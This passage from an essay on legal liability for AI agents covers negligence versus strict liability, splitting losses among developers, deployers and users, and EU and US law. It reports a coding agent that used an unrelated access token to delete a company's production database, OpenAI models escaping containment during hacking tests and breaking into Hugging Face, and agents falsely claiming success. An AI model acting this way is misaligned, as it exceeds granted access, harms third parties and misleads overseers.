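A third answer is to shield optimistic people from liability. Luppi and Parisi (2016), in *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors*, find that this may often be the best way to correct their optimism. They also prefer comparative negligence, which reduces a careless victim's compensation in proportion to fault, to contributory negligence, which traditionally denies it altogether. Shielding optimists seems most useful when someone else can prevent the accident and judges the risk better. It is a poor answer when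 the victim is a bystander who cannot prevent the harm a firm's agent causes.

### What negligence leaves out

A negligence rule works only if a court can find out whether the firm took care. A firm with accurate beliefs runs the test if courts discover at least 40% of skipped tests, but the firm that perceives half the risk runs it only if they discover at least 80%. A firm that uses AI agents can make lapses easier to discover by logging every test and approval. The log would show that an engineer approved a deletion, but not whether the engineer was too tired of requests to read that one.

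A negligence rule also gives a careful firm no reason to do less of a risky activity. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* illustrates this with drivers. Drivers who pay only when careless have a reason to drive carefully, but when deciding how much to drive, they ignore the harm that careful driving still causes. Making them pay for every pedestrian they injure keeps them careful and also leads them to drive only when the trip is worth the expected payments.

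Suppose a task is worth 7 to the firm in the example. With the test, the total cost to everyone is 9: 4 for the test and 5 in expected harm. The firm therefore should not do the task. Under negligence, it pays only the 4 for the test, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability, a firm with accurate beliefs would decline. But the firm that perceives half the risk expects to pay only 5 if it skips the test, so it goes ahead without testing. Strict liability therefore reliably discourages excessive activity only when the firm knows the risk.

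The current American debate centers on the harm that remains after reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would treat advanced AI like blasting under the law, so that the injurer pays even after taking every precaution. This rule, known as strict liability, has gained support, but Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies to take over their customers' businesses.

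### Developer, deployer or user?

An AI agent has no assets, so a person or company has to pay. The three main candidates are the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built it into a product and offers it to others, and the user who gives it a task. Even a simple failure can involve all three.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for trials. When it had a problem with its credentials, it tried to fix it on its own. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud account in a file unrelated to the task and used the token to delete the storage volume that contained the database.

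A better-trained model might have stopped to ask. The agent product could have blocked the deletion until someone approved it. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, and the cloud provider could have asked for confirmation. To decide who should pay in such a case, it helps to ask who knew how often the agent makes such mistakes, who could have required approval for the action, and who can pay.

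| Party | What it is likely to know | What it can change | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves in tests and across many customers | Training, and how the model reports its confidence | Large for the leading companies, perhaps none for an open-source project |
| Deployer | How often its own product fails or falsely claims success | Tools, default permissions, approval gates | Varies widely |
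| User | What the task is and what a failure would cost | Which tasks to delegate, access, backups | Varies widely, and usually small for consumers |

The case for making the developer pay is strongest when the fault lies in the model, such as when it often reports success after failing. The developer can correct this for thousands of customers, who can't retrain the model themselves. But the developer may not know that a customer has left an access token with broad permissions in a file the agent can read. Customers would also have less reason to keep backups if the developer had to pay for every loss.

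Deployers usually choose the agent's tools and decide when it must stop for approval. They are also the easiest party for an injured outsider to identify. But a new deployer may have a short record and may depend on a developer that changes the model with little notice.

The user knows most about the stakes. A business with its own engineers can restrict an agent's access and check its past results before trusting it with a database, but a consumer can do little of this. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase has warned customers that they will bear the losses if they give an AI agent their login details. This policy discourages a risky practice but leaves the loss with people who have little means of judging the agent.

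Dividing every loss equally would weaken everyone's incentives. If the three parties in the numerical example each paid a third of the harm, whichever of them ran the test would spend 4 and save about 1.7, so none would run it, even with accurate beliefs. A better rule would give each party its own duties and make any party that neglects a duty bear the resulting loss. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a similar division for cybersecurity, in which developers, companies that host models, deployers and users must each secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in such a division, which spreads responsibility beyond the developer.

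An injured outsider shouldn't have to work out which party failed in its duty. Joint and several liability lets the outsider collect the full amount from any responsible party, which can then recover a share from the others. The outsider gets paid even if one responsible party is bankrupt, and the companies, which have the logs, argue about the cause among themselves.

### Long chains of delegation

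Duties are harder to divide when agents delegate to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that a chain of agents can pass along a harmful misunderstanding because each one carries out any request that doesn't break a firm rule. It recommends that agents question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them. For irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or making a trade, it also calls for stricter "liability firebreaks".

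A firm could require a named company to accept liability for everything further down the chain before an agent subcontracts an irreversible task. If no company accepted, the agent would have to stop and ask. Without this rule, each company might pass the risk to the next by contract until the risk reached one that couldn't pay.

It can also be unclear who is responsible within a single company. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers assign four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work.

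Some agents may have no company behind them. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability doesn't reach an agent without an owner. The only parties left to pursue might then be those that supply the agent's computing power or payment account.

### Caps, warranties, indemnities and insurance

Companies can also divide losses by contract. Many suppliers cap their liability, which weakens their incentive to take care, just as optimism does. In the numerical example, a supplier that is strictly liable for at most 50 expects the test to save it 2.5, the same as a supplier that perceives half the risk. A supplier with accurate beliefs would run the test only if the cap were at least 80. A company with few assets has the same weak incentive without any contract, because it can't lose more than it owns. The effects multiply, so a supplier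 that has a cap of 50 and perceives half the risk behaves as if it perceived only a quarter, and even a negligence rule doesn't lead it to run the test.

A warranty is a promise about performance, for example that no more than 5% of an agent's completion claims will be false. An optimistic supplier may charge little for one because it expects to pay out rarely. If the supplier is wrong, the warranty protects the customer, provided that outside tests are used to determine which claims were false and that the supplier can afford to pay many customers at once.

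Under an indemnity, one company agrees to cover another's liability to outsiders. If a deployer indemnifies its users, they may give the agent more access than they should. The deployer can limit this by covering only users who take specific precautions, such as keeping the approval gate on deletions.

Insurance can correct for a firm's optimism because it replaces an uncertain loss with a known premium. If an insurer charges 30% more than the claims it expects, the strictly liable firm in the example pays a premium of 13 without the test and 6.5 with it. The test costs 4 and reduces the premium by 6.5, so the firm runs it, whatever it believes about the risk. This works only if the insurer knows the agent's record and can check that the firm runs the test.

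The firm wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, though. If it perceives half the risk, it expects to pay 5 in damages if it skips both the test and the insurance, and 10.5 if it buys both. The law or a customer's contract would have to require the policy. Insurance is also expensive. Franzoni's *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* cites evidence that the extra charge on top of expected claims, called the loading, is often 30% to 40%. The loading could be higher for AI agents, because an insurer's old claims data may not predict claims for a new model.

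### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date from 9 December. The original wording would have left products launched on 9 December under neither law, since the old directive covers only products from before that day.

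The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. Its introductory text specifies that the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer. If a model supplied by another company makes the agent defective, each company can be liable for the full damages.

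Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An ordinary failure does not by itself prove a defect. Courts must consider how the product is presented, so a company that advertises its agent as highly reliable may raise the standard it has to meet.

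The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Failure caused by a defective AI agent | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A household robot injures a resident | Yes |
| An agent wipes a family's private photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because the victim is a company and the data are professional |
| An agent sends a consumer's savings to the wrong account | No, because the only loss is money |

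Companies like PocketOS therefore have to rely on their contracts or other national law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Contracts cannot reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person, although companies can divide the cost among themselves under national law. A court can reduce the payment if the victim was partly at fault, but not because someone else's actions contributed to the harm. If an engineer at another company carelessly approves a defective agent's dangerous command, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount.

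National law still governs most negligence claims in Europe. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to bring, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new law, while centre-right members consider the AI Act sufficient. One Green member wants the new law to cover testing and development too. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system.

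Courts have rejected some attempts to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

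On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its search engine's AI-generated summaries. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

Both cases concern false information, but an agent can also delete files or spend money. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. This would extend the idea behind vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed. The usual rule doesn't fit neatly, because software can't commit a legal wrong. A court could instead ask whether a human employee would have been negligent to do the same thing, such as deleting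 a storage volume without checking what it held.

American regulators seem to be moving in this direction. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that liability under consumer protection law extends to what a company's agents do, although criminal hacking laws may be narrower. A bipartisan group of senators also wants civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. But Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

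### Can a known record make reliance negligent?

One approach is Judge Learned Hand's rule, from a 1947 American case, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. This is the comparison used earlier to decide when a review is worthwhile. Suppose again that a review costs $20 and catches half of all faults. A firm's agent writes a patch for a booking system and states a 95% chance of success. A faulty patch would cost the firm's customers $400 (also invented).

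If the chance of a fault is 5%, as the agent states, the review prevents an expected loss of $10 and isn't worth its cost. But if the firm's records show that 20% of such patches fail, the review prevents an expected loss of $40. A firm that knew this and skipped the review would fail Hand's test. The agent's stated 95% confidence would be a weak defence, because the firm's own records showed that the agent was overconfident.

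Using an agent with a poor record is negligent only if the firm skips a worthwhile precaution. The same firm could reasonably let the agent edit a private copy of the code, or merge the agent's patches after a review.

A pending case against OpenAI raises the related question of what the company knew about its agents' behaviour. In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reportedly took almost a week to realise that it was responsible. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company already knew that hundreds of its agents were out of control. If the nonprofit proves this, OpenAI failed to act on a known danger. Even if OpenAI didn't know, a court could still ask whether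 it should have monitored its agents better.

Negligence law limits a firm's temptation to protect itself by not keeping records, because courts can also consider what a reasonable firm would have found out. The new EU directive limits this temptation for manufacturers too. Once a victim has shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its records of false completion claims. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose what it has, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

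Records can also help a defendant. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their risk controls, since jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. A firm has good evidence that it took care if it can produce its recalibration table, the gates it based on that table and the results of its planted-fault tests. A firm that buys its agent also needs the supplier's records and should make access to them a condition of the contract.
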